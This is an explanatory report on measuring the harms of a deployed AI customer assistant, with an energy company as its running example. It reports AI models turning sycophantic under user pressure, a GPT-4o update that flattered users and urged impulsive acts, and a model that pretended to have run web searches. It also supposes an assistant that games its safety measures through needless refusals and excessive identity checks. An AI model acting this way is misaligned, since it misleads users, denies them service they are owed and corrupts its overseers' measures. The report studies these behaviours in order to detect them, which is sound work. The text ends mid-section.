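*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary version, and the other three were instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. Each version was asked questions with known answers, and a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer at the end in 81.9 per cent of cases, the ordinary version in 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version in 8.7 per cent. On neutral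 questions, where nobody argued, all four did about equally well.

Next, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly in satisfaction, although their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 points. A company comparing those two by satisfaction survey would have had no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

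However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so the participants never saw the wrong answers, and the study does not show that people prefer falsehoods. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so a version that corrected people more gently might have kept its accuracy and scored higher on satisfaction. In a second study, 198 people each revised emails with one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly, which suggests that sycophancy does not measurably harm the results of every task.

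Not everybody wants a sycophantic assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6 per cent of participants chose one, while the rest chose a neutral or a challenging assistant. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

At the energy company, a customer may insist that he can stop paying while he disputes a bill. If the assistant agrees, the customer leaves the chat content and gets a late fee the following month. An assistant that politely held to the correct rule might get a satisfaction score of 3.

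### People nobody asks

The survey goes only to the user, who may not be the person affected. Staff at the energy company might rate the assistant's draft replies to complaints highly because the drafts save them time. If a draft courteously refuses a refund that the company owes, the customer who complained loses the money, but the staff survey does not reach her. A customer might also persuade the assistant to move an unpaid bill to a former flatmate's name. He would be satisfied, and the flatmate, who may not be a customer, would get the debt. The company's list of harms needs a separate entry for harm to people who never use the system.

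User satisfaction scores also leave out the other person in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in their dispute. After a non-sycophantic AI reply, 75 per cent of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

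However, an additional experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with 1,099 participants, compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic replies had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different things, but their different comparisons may also matter, because a reply that tells people they were wrong can prompt an apology that a neutral reply would not. The effect of an agreeable assistant on third parties is therefore less certain than the gap between 75 and 50 per cent suggests.

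### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in everyday use of Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by three kinds of risk. The user could come away with false beliefs, for instance if Claude confirmed a delusion, could hand moral judgements over to Claude, or could let it make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers call these risks "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

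Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the severe kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. These rates are approximate. The model's labels were within one level of a human's label more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

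The evidence on approval comes from a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 per cent of interactions overall, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas. Approval was also above the baseline where users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. In the December conversations, most such users still held the belief and expressed no regret, so they had no reason to complain.

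Approval in the rated data rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Over the same period, the share of interactions with moderate or severe potential also rose, most sharply around June 2025. Someone tracking only user ratings would have concluded that the product was improving. The study could not establish the cause. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have fewer of them to complain about, and the mix of rated conversations changes.

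Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it does not identify which reply the user liked. A person who spends an hour discussing a break-up with Claude may be grateful for its patience but not care about its verdict on her partner. Users also never saw a reply without the risky behaviour, so nobody knows how they would have rated one. The ratings therefore cannot show that users prefer the risky behaviour, and the experiments are better evidence on that question. The ratings do show that a company cannot treat high approval as a sign of low risk.

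### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, one of which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

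Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI was researching related issues, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. It released the new version on the basis of the favourable test results and user data, despite the testers' impressions.

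The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases on this kind of qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

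OpenAI wrote this account within days of the rollback. It gives no approval figures and does not estimate how many people were harmed, and no published experiment separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. The account is still strong evidence about the measurements, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to defend a popular update but said that launching it was the wrong decision.

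Training on people's preferences does not always have this result. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, which were designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. Its choices did not change the rate of such replies much. The carefully trained scorer thus avoided the strong bias that raw ratings might have introduced, but it did not correct the problem.

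The energy company does not train a model, but it can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If it tries two sets of instructions for its assistant and keeps the one with the higher satisfaction score, it may gradually end up with an assistant that tells customers what they want to hear.

### How an average hides 200 customers

Even when customers realise that something has gone wrong, the average may barely move. Suppose 3 per cent of the energy company's customers leave a rating, which gives 6,000 ratings from 200,000 conversations. The assistant badly misleads 200 customers in a month. If they respond at the same rate as everyone else, they leave six ratings. Suppose all six would have averaged 4.5 but fall to 1:

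change in the average = (6 ÷ 6,000) × (4.5 − 1) = 0.0035

The average drops from 4.5 to 4.4965, which a dashboard with one decimal place still shows as 4.5. Chance alone would move the average by more than this drop. If individual ratings typically lie about one point from the average (a standard deviation of 1), the average of 6,000 ratings has a standard error of about 0.013, nearly four times the drop.

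Collecting more ratings would not make the drop bigger. If all 200,000 customers responded, the 200 would still be one in a thousand, and the average would still fall by 0.0035. The assistant would have to mislead about 5,700 customers a month to lower the average by a tenth of a point, and all of them would have to know they had been misled when they gave their rating.

The low response rate is a separate problem, because the company hears from only six of the 200. Even 3 per cent may be optimistic. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, users rated about 0.6 per cent of its turns, and about 2 per cent of conversations contained a rating. At 2 per cent, the energy company would hear from four.

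The customers who respond may also differ from those who don't. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes this at Rork App, a company whose AI system builds mobile apps. Its users reliably clicked "dislike" when an app crashed but often did not click "like" when it worked. Suppose 90 per cent of the energy company's customers are satisfied, but only 2 per cent of them leave a rating, while 12 per cent of the dissatisfied do. The company would get 3,600 ratings from satisfied customers and 2,400 from dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction would appear to be 60 per cent.

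Ratings can also be biased the other way, because a customer who gives up halfway through a chat may never reach the rating box. In the Claude data, about four in five ratings were positive, so complaints are not always the majority. Kryzhanouski's account covers one company and gives no response rates, so the energy company would have to find out which way its own ratings are biased.

One partial remedy is to weight the answers. If customers over 70 make up 20 per cent of users but only 10 per cent of those who respond, each of their ratings can count double and every other rating slightly less than once. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) uses a method of this kind to make the results of voluntary surveys more representative. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the company has recorded. It cannot correct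 for the missing answer of a customer who was too upset to respond when another of the same age did respond, or for errors that customers have not noticed.

### What ratings can still reveal

Ratings are still useful for finding faults that users notice. OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

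The Claude data also include cases where approval was substantially below the baseline. In these, users appeared to have acted against their own values under the assistant's influence, or to have adopted moral judgements that were not really theirs. Some, for example, had sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. But Sharma and colleagues identified these cases largely by looking for signs of regret in the conversation, so low ratings were to be expected. The result shows that people give an assistant lower ratings for harm they have recognised, but most users who came to believe something false have not recognised the harm.

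The energy company can learn more from its ratings by reading the conversations behind the bad ones. Six ratings of 1 barely change an average of 6,000 ratings, but each one identifies a conversation that staff can read. If 5 per cent of ratings are a 1 or a 2, staff would have 300 conversations to read a month, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. They should also read the comments left with good ratings. In one of the surveys in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, many people who gave a high rating also left a negative comment, perhaps hoping that somebody would fix the fault.

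Some companies look at what users do instead of asking them. Rork App tracks how often users go back to an earlier version of their app. It also has an AI model judge from users' messages whether they are making progress. According to Kryzhanouski, the model's scores had a 67 per cent correlation with whether users were still using the product 30 days later, compared with 34 per cent for satisfaction surveys. That may help a company reach frustrated users sooner, but user retention is no better than satisfaction as a measure of safety. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to the assistant that had wrongly taken their side.

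To find harm that customers have not noticed, the energy company also has to compare some of the conversations they rated 5 with its own records, which do not depend on how customers felt.

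## Choosing which harms to measure

The energy company could compare its assistant's conversations with its records in hundreds of ways, but it has the staff for only a few. To choose among them, it can first list everyone the assistant could harm and what each of them could lose, then look for the hazards that could lead to those losses. For each hazard, it identifies the safeguard that should prevent the harm, and only then defines a measure. A team that starts from its logs instead will probably measure only what the logs already contain.

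### Who could lose what

The list of people who could be harmed has to include some who never use the assistant. A mother may hold the account while her son depends on a ventilator. A woman who has left a violent partner is in danger if the assistant gives him her new address. A former flatmate who receives somebody else's bill may have no contract with the company.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for outside assessors that covers affected communities as well as managers, developers and users. Kim and colleagues tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that assessors can use the procedure to find problems. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process makes a system less harmful.

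The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) suggests turning the list of people into a list of losses by working out what each group values and treating the loss of it as something to prevent. Anything a group finds unacceptable to lose counts, including a company's reputation as well as a customer's life. The energy company should therefore write beside each loss who would suffer it. Otherwise wrong refunds may get more attention than wrongly refused payment plans, because the company's accounts show the money it loses but not the money its customers lose.

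### From losses to hazards

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that the handbook teaches, works from losses back to their causes in four steps.

Analysts begin by naming the losses and hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard narrowly, as a state of the system that the designers can control and that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Engineers at a nuclear power station can't control the wind or move a nearby city, but they can control whether the station releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The description of a hazard should not name a component. For example, the hazard may be that a household with medical equipment has no correct warning that its power will go off. An AI assistant that invents a date could cause this, but so could a badly worded letter. Leveson and Thomas also rule out the word "unsafe" in these descriptions, because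 it doesn't specify what to prevent, and recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

The energy company might start with four hazards: a household with medical equipment has no correct warning of a power cut, a person has access to another customer's data, an eligible customer has no payment plan, and a refund doesn't match what the company owes. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "every household with medical equipment must have a correct warning". A further constraint is that, if the hazard occurs anyway, the company must find out and reach the household before the power goes off.

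Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The supplier updates the model, the company writes the instructions, and the assistant answers customers, transfers them to staff and changes their payment plans. Logs, complaints and ratings go back to the company. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which the handbook calls a process model. The assistant's picture of a customer comes from her account record and what she has typed, so it is wrong if she uses medical equipment but is missing from the company's register. Drawing the diagram may already reveal a gap, such as nobody updating the assistant when engineers reschedule a power cut.

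The third step is to check each action in the diagram for four ways it could create a hazard: the controller may fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long. For example, the assistant can transfer customers to the emergency team. It could fail to transfer a customer who mentions a ventilator, transfer her at 3 a.m. to a line that nobody answers, ask 20 minutes of billing questions first, or close the chat before an adviser picks up. Each entry has to include the context, because the same transfer that is dangerous at 3 a.m. is the right action at noon.

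Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain why each of these things might happen. The assistant might fail to transfer the customer because the register updates overnight and she joined it that afternoon. It might also fail because the company's instructions mention ventilators and she wrote "my son's breathing machine". Or the assistant might request the transfer correctly, but the telephone system might drop it. In the first case nothing has broken, since the register updated on schedule. Each scenario points to a safeguard that the company can measure, such as how soon the assistant can see a new registration.

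Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson created the theory behind the method, and the only evidence their handbook cites is presentations at MIT workshops. The results also depend on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A company using STPA for the first time will probably miss some causes.

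### When a list of failures is enough

Failure modes and effects analysis is simpler. The analyst lists the parts of a system, how each part can fail, and the consequences. According to Leveson and Thomas, breaking a system up like this works if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and have no feedback loops, and if the analyst can examine their interactions one pair of parts at a time.

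Suppose the energy company also has a tool that reads photographs of gas meters and sends the readings to the billing program. It can misread a digit, fail to read the picture or read the wrong meter. The billing program rejects any reading far from the expected one, and the customer can check the accepted readings against the meter. One page would cover these errors and checks, and somebody could write it in an afternoon.

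A list of failures helps little when harm comes from the way working parts interact. The handbook gives an example from the coast of Washington state, where a rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, the motion of the ferries triggered the devices. The disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived, although neither the ferries nor the devices had failed. The energy company's assistant is also part of a larger system, in which customers act on its answers, staff come to rely on it and the supplier can change its model. At least its worst hazards justify the longer analysis.

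### Two guides to coverage

Even a careful analysis can overlook a whole type of problem. Two recent frameworks can serve as checklists. One is the set of six monitoring categories in the NIST report by Rao and colleagues:

| Category | What it covers | Example at the energy company |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong advice after a price change |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | An outage during a storm |
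| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality output | Customers who can't tell a guess from a fact |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A caller who tricks the assistant into revealing an address |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Chat records that the company keeps for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on human flourishing | Households across a region that put off heating after bad advice |

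To develop these categories, NIST staff drafted one set from 23 papers and separately asked three language models for about six categories based on the papers' abstracts. They used both sets to write a draft, which they revised after 157 people discussed it at a workshop. There may be six categories partly because staff asked the models for about that many. The method shows which problems researchers and practitioners talk about, which is useful for a checklist, but a problem that people mention often is not necessarily dangerous.

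The report maps challenges but sets no standard, so a company cannot claim to comply with it. One workshop participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the categories only partly solve that problem. None of them is specifically about harm to an individual, so a wrong answer about a ventilator would come under functionality, as would a wrong answer about office hours.

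Kasneci and Kasneci instead start by asking whether people can still notice and correct a system's errors. They divide this into five layers of "integrity". Epistemic integrity means that the system presents evidence and uncertainty honestly. Control integrity means that permissions and limits on the system's actions hold, even under attack. Temporal integrity means that the system stays safe through long conversations, stored memories and updates. The organisational layer covers people's power to audit the system, overrule it and assign responsibility, and the ecosystem layer covers the health of the information that people and future systems rely on.

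The perspective piece also suggests indicators, which it describes as illustrative, such as the number of unauthorised attempts to use a tool per 1,000 tool calls. It has no data on how common the failures are, so it can suggest which failures to measure but can't show which to measure first.

The five-layer framework barely covers plain outages, and the six-category framework has no separate category for whether staff can still stop the system. Going through both might take the energy company a morning. When considering temporal integrity, for instance, the company might realise that the assistant saves notes between chats, so a mistaken note that a household has a backup battery could affect every later answer about power cuts. An empty category is a reason to look again, but the company doesn't have to invent a measure to fill it.

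### Writing a measure down

A measure needs six entries: the event, the denominator, the severity, the affected group, the data source and the owner. The table lists them for the energy company's four hazards. The monthly numbers are invented, and "disconnection" covers both planned power cuts and disconnection for debt. The severity levels are 1 (inconvenience), 2 (a loss the company can fully put right), 3 (a serious loss of money, privacy or access to a service) and 4 (a threat to life or lasting injury).

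| | Wrong disconnection advice | Disclosure of another customer's data | Wrongful refusal of a payment plan | Wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | A medically dependent customer gets false information about whether or when the power will go off | Someone without authority gets personal data about another customer | An eligible customer asks for a plan and doesn't get one | The assistant pays the wrong amount, the wrong account or someone with no claim |
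| **Denominator** | Conversations in which such customers ask about losing power (500) | Conversations in which the assistant opens an account record (120,000) | Eligible customers who ask for a plan (1,000) | Refunds issued (3,000) |
| **Severity** | 4 | 3, or 4 if the data could lead a violent person to someone's home | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| **Affected group** | Anyone in the household who needs the equipment | The person whose data it is | Customers in debt | Customers who must repay money or whose refund went elsewhere |
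| **Data source** | Conversations, compared with the outage schedule, the disconnection list and the medical register | Log of opened records, compared with the identity that each customer confirmed | Account data for everyone who asked, compared with the eligibility rules | Payments, compared with bills and meter readings |
| **Owner** | Head of services for vulnerable customers | Data protection officer | Head of customer support | Head of billing |

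The choice of denominator can make the same events look common or negligible. If five medically dependent customers get false information in a month, that is 1 per cent of the 500 conversations in which it could have happened, 0.06 per cent of the 8,000 conversations with such customers, and 0.0025 per cent of the assistant's 200,000 conversations overall. All three figures are correct, but only the first describes the risk to a customer in a conversation where the error could occur.

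For payment plans, wrongful refusal is better measured as a share of eligible customers than as a share of all refusals, because the second figure also depends on how many ineligible people apply. Suppose the assistant refuses 50 of the 1,000 eligible customers and 450 ineligible ones, so that 10 per cent of its refusals are wrong. If 900 more ineligible people apply the next month and it refuses them all, that figure falls to 3.6 per cent (50 out of 1,400), even though the assistant still refuses 5 per cent of eligible customers.

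Severity should reflect what could plausibly have happened, because the actual outcome depends partly on luck. If the assistant gives a household false information and the engineers then cancel the power cut, nobody is harmed, but the event still counts as a 4. This follows the worst-case reasoning in the STPA definition of a hazard.

The owner is the person who has to act on the figure. Kim and colleagues include a matrix that sets out each person's responsibility at every stage of an AI system's life, which helps to prevent a measure from being assigned to a whole department with no one person responsible for it. Leveson and Thomas add that an independent group may need to do the monitoring if managers face conflicting pressures. At the energy company, the head of debt collection would be a poor choice to own the measure of wrongly refused payment plans, because that person has a target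 for money recovered.

### Leading and lagging indicators

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the recommendation of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel, usually called the Baker Panel, to examine how it managed safety at its five American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel concentrated on process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, rather than personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls.

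Before the explosion, BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. Those rates were improving, and the panel concluded that they had given the company a false sense of confidence. Using harnesses to prevent falls can lower the injury rate without making a corroded pipe any safer. Major explosions are also rare, so a refinery can run for years without one while its safeguards deteriorate.

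An injury rate is a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already occurred. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue equipment inspections, measure the weakening of safeguards before anyone is hurt. Relying on a lagging indicator was part of BP's mistake, but the larger part was relying on one that measured a different kind of accident.

Leading indicators alone would not have been enough. BP tracked some figures relevant to process safety, but the panel found that the company had apparently not understood or accepted what they implied. BP also combined the refineries' figures before they reached senior managers, who therefore no longer saw formal results for each site. The panel thought staff were probably reporting too few near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It found no trusting relationship between managers and workers at three of the five refineries,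 which is unlikely to have encouraged people to report.

The panel worked in 2006, after the disaster, and cannot show that a particular indicator would have prevented it. Leveson was one of its 11 members, so the panel's report is not fully independent support for her views. Its account of what BP measured is still good evidence, because the panel had close access to the company and let BP check the report for factual errors.

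For the energy company, a lagging indicator would be the number of medically dependent households that lost power without a correct warning. There might be only two such households a year, too few to show whether things were getting worse. Leading indicators could include the share of newly registered households whose records the assistant can access within an hour, and how long someone takes to answer a transferred call at night.

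Leveson and Thomas derive leading indicators from the assumptions behind each safeguard. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, maintenance work had disabled the audible alert that should have warned the air traffic controller of a conflict, and he didn't know. Somebody could have checked the assumption that the alert was working. For each leading indicator, Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away an unwelcome result.

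A leading indicator is a proxy for harm and may be a poor one. If the wait for night calls doubles but nobody gets help any later because customers are using a text line, the wait time no longer measures a safeguard that matters.

### Testing for validity and gaming

A measure is valid if it captures the harm it is meant to capture. One way to test this is to apply the measure to cases where the company already knows whether harm occurred. If the energy company has upheld 20 complaints about wrongly refused payment plans and its measure detects only 12 of them, it misses two in five of the cases that customers managed to prove. The company should also test the measure on proper refusals to see how many it wrongly counts as harmful.

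A measure can also fail because it covers the wrong people. If "medically dependent" means "on the register", the measure leaves out people who never registered, whom the assistant is most likely to mishandle. The company should also include anyone who mentions medical equipment in a conversation.

Some figures are ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that if staff approve nearly every output unchanged, either the system is very good or the review is a formality. Similarly, a rise in reported near misses could mean more danger or more honest reporting, so a target to reduce these reports would be a mistake.

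Turning a measure into a target can also make it a worse measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. The Independent reported that before 2006, performance contracts and variable pay at BP's American refineries depended mainly on personal safety figures. This shows how pay can direct managers' attention to one kind of accident when another kind is more deadly, though it is not evidence that anyone falsified the figures.

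Each of the energy company's four measures could improve without customers being any safer. If the assistant answered every question about power cuts by telling people to phone, it would give no false information, but customers with ventilators would have to wait in a queue. It could avoid disclosing data by demanding so much proof of identity that people couldn't get into their own accounts. It could reduce wrong refunds by refusing more refunds, including some that the company owed. The payment plan measure in the table counts every eligible customer who asks for a plan and doesn't get one, including those who give up because the assistant keeps asking for documents. But approving every request would bring that count to zero and leave some people with instalments they couldn't afford.

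The company can pair each measure with one that would get worse if somebody took the shortcut:

| Measure | Companion measure |
|---|---|
| Wrong disconnection advice | Time until the customer has a correct answer |
| Disclosure of data | Customers locked out of their own accounts |
| Wrongful refusal of a payment plan | Plans that break down within three months |
| Wrong refund | Refunds owed but not paid |

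People whose pay depends on a figure should not decide which cases count towards it. The company should also set aside some cases that it never uses to adjust the assistant's instructions. Otherwise it may end up with an assistant that handles the measured cases well but similar ones badly.

### How much to measure

There is no agreed rule for how much measurement an AI system needs. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether monitoring should depend on risk, and Rao and colleagues list this among their open questions. Kasneci and Kasneci base control of AI agents on the risk of each action: a system may carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person should confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Measurement can follow the same principle. The effort should depend on how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether the company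 can reverse it, and whether anyone would notice it without being told to look.

Small losses spread across many customers are easy to neglect. If an AI assistant told 50,000 customers that a cheaper tariff cost £2 a year more than it does, they could together lose £100,000 by staying on their more expensive one, but hardly anyone would notice or complain. By contrast, a wrong refund of £2,000 would probably show up when the accounts were next reconciled.

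Many organisations rank risks by multiplying severity by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas object that estimates of likelihood are often wild guesses, and that people challenge a number less readily than a judgement in words. The objection is strong for a new AI system, which has no history in the job, but weakens once the system has run for some months and the company can count events. Until then, the energy company would do better to rank its hazards by severity, reach, reversibility and the chance that somebody notices, and to give close attention to any hazard that could kill someone, however unlikely it seems.

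Wrong disconnection advice could be fatal, and the household may not notice the mistake until the power goes off, so the company could have staff read all 500 relevant conversations every month. At five minutes each, that would take about 42 hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working time. Reading all 200,000 conversations would take more than 100 full-time staff. For wrong refunds, it is probably enough to compare payments with bills automatically and check the mismatches. For disclosures and refused payment plans, which fall in between, automatic checks can pick out suspicious cases for staff to read.

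Measurement takes time, and it can also intrude on privacy. To find out whether the assistant has disclosed private data, somebody may have to read private conversations. Rao and colleagues list this conflict among the barriers to monitoring. The company can limit the damage by hiding names and account numbers from reviewers who don't need them and by deleting the copies afterwards.

Ordinary metrics are enough for some systems. The energy company's office staff might use an AI search tool to find instructions for setting up a printer or booking a meeting room. If it returns the wrong page, the person notices within seconds and searches again, and nobody outside the office is affected. The company only needs to measure the tool's speed, availability, cost and the share of searches that people have to repeat.

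The harms a company's search tool can cause could change even if the model stays the same. Staff might start using the tool to look up the rules on disconnecting customers, or the IT department might let it reset passwords. Leveson and Thomas use the term "signposts" for events that should trigger a new check of the assumptions behind a system's safeguards. When the company installs the tool, it can list two signposts in advance, which are adding a new kind of document to the index and giving the tool any ability to take actions.

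## Estimating how often a harm occurs

The energy company can have staff read all 500 of the month's conversations about losing power, but other harms could turn up anywhere among the assistant's 200,000 conversations, so the company has to estimate their rate from part of the records. Suppose it wants to know how often the assistant gives a harmful answer about money, meaning a false statement that would cost the customer at least £20 if she acted on it. The true number, which the company doesn't know, is 400 conversations a month, or 0.2 per cent. When a harm is this rare, a small error in the method can be larger than the rate.

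### What to log

Staff can't judge an answer from the text of the chat alone. If the assistant quoted a balance, staff need to know what the balance was at that moment, because it may have changed since. For each conversation, the log should include both sides' messages, the records the assistant looked up, any actions it took and their results, the time, and the versions of the model and of the company's instructions.

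A full log also lets a company try a new model on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed users' personal details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off before a reply, and had a newer model write the reply. A judge model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but one was 21 times too low. It predicted that the new model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system. The energy company would face the same problem if it replayed old chats without the billing records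 the assistant had looked up.

The company must also decide whether to count messages, conversations or customers. If 0.2 per cent of conversations are harmful and the risk is the same each time, a customer who has ten conversations has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one harmful conversation. Some problems can't be seen in a single message. OpenAI notes that signs of a user's risk of self-harm can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. People who label conversations therefore need to see the whole conversation, and sometimes the customer's earlier ones.

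### Writing a labelling rule

A good labelling rule should lead two people to label a conversation the same way without discussing it. The definition above leaves some cases unclear. If the assistant correctly states the late fee but doesn't mention that this customer is exempt, has it made a false statement? Does a monthly loss of £15 count as £15 or £180? The company should settle these cases in writing, with an example of each, and name the record that staff must check before they label an answer false.

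Staff also need a "cannot tell" label. Suppose they read 1,000 conversations, mark two as harmful and can't judge another ten because the log is incomplete. The share of harmful conversations in the sample could be from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, so the company should report the number it couldn't judge as well as the number marked harmful.

The rule will change as staff meet new cases. If the company revises it in June, staff should relabel some of May's conversations under the new version. Otherwise, a change in the definition may look like a change in the assistant's behavior. Pinterest does this for its daily estimates of how many views go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

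### Checking that people agree

Two people should label some of the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose each of them marks ten conversations in 1,000 as harmful, but they choose only five of the same ones. They agree on 990 of the 1,000, or 99 per cent, although they agree on only five of the 15 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

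kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 1 per cent of conversations at random would agree 98.02 per cent of the time. With observed agreement of 99 per cent, kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A kappa of 0.49 is a reason to read the disputed cases together and rewrite the rule.

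How well reviewers agree depends on the question, and it is easier to agree that someone has mentioned self-harm than to agree on the best reply. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), psychologists checked conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for suicide or self-harm risk, and two reviewers agreed on 97 per cent of 343 conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable and agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

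Human labels contain errors too. If a tired staff member wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000, that adds one false case for every two real ones. A second person should check every conversation that anyone marks as harmful, and a sample of the rest.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to estimate how often a harm occurs relies only on human reviewers. The company's software assigns a random number to every conversation in the month, and staff read the 1,000 conversations with the lowest numbers. They must not replace long or tedious conversations with easier ones. At five minutes per conversation, the review takes about 83 hours, or half a month's work for one person.

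Suppose staff find two harmful conversations in the sample, a rate of 0.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.72 per cent, or about 50 to 1,440 harmful conversations across the whole month. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples. The company can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1 per cent, but it could easily miss a doubling. If staff find five harmful conversations the next month, the assistant may not have changed. If the rate is constant and there are seven cases over the two months, at least five would fall in the second month about 23 per cent of the time.

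More reading helps slowly. To estimate the rate to within about 0.05 percentage points either way, staff would have to read some 31,000 conversations.

### Adding a judge model

A judge model can label all 200,000 conversations. The company should add one only after people can apply the rule consistently, since it needs reliable human labels to check the judge against. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent:

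| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 1,996 | 2,356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 197,604 | 197,644 |
| Total | 400 | 199,600 | 200,000 |

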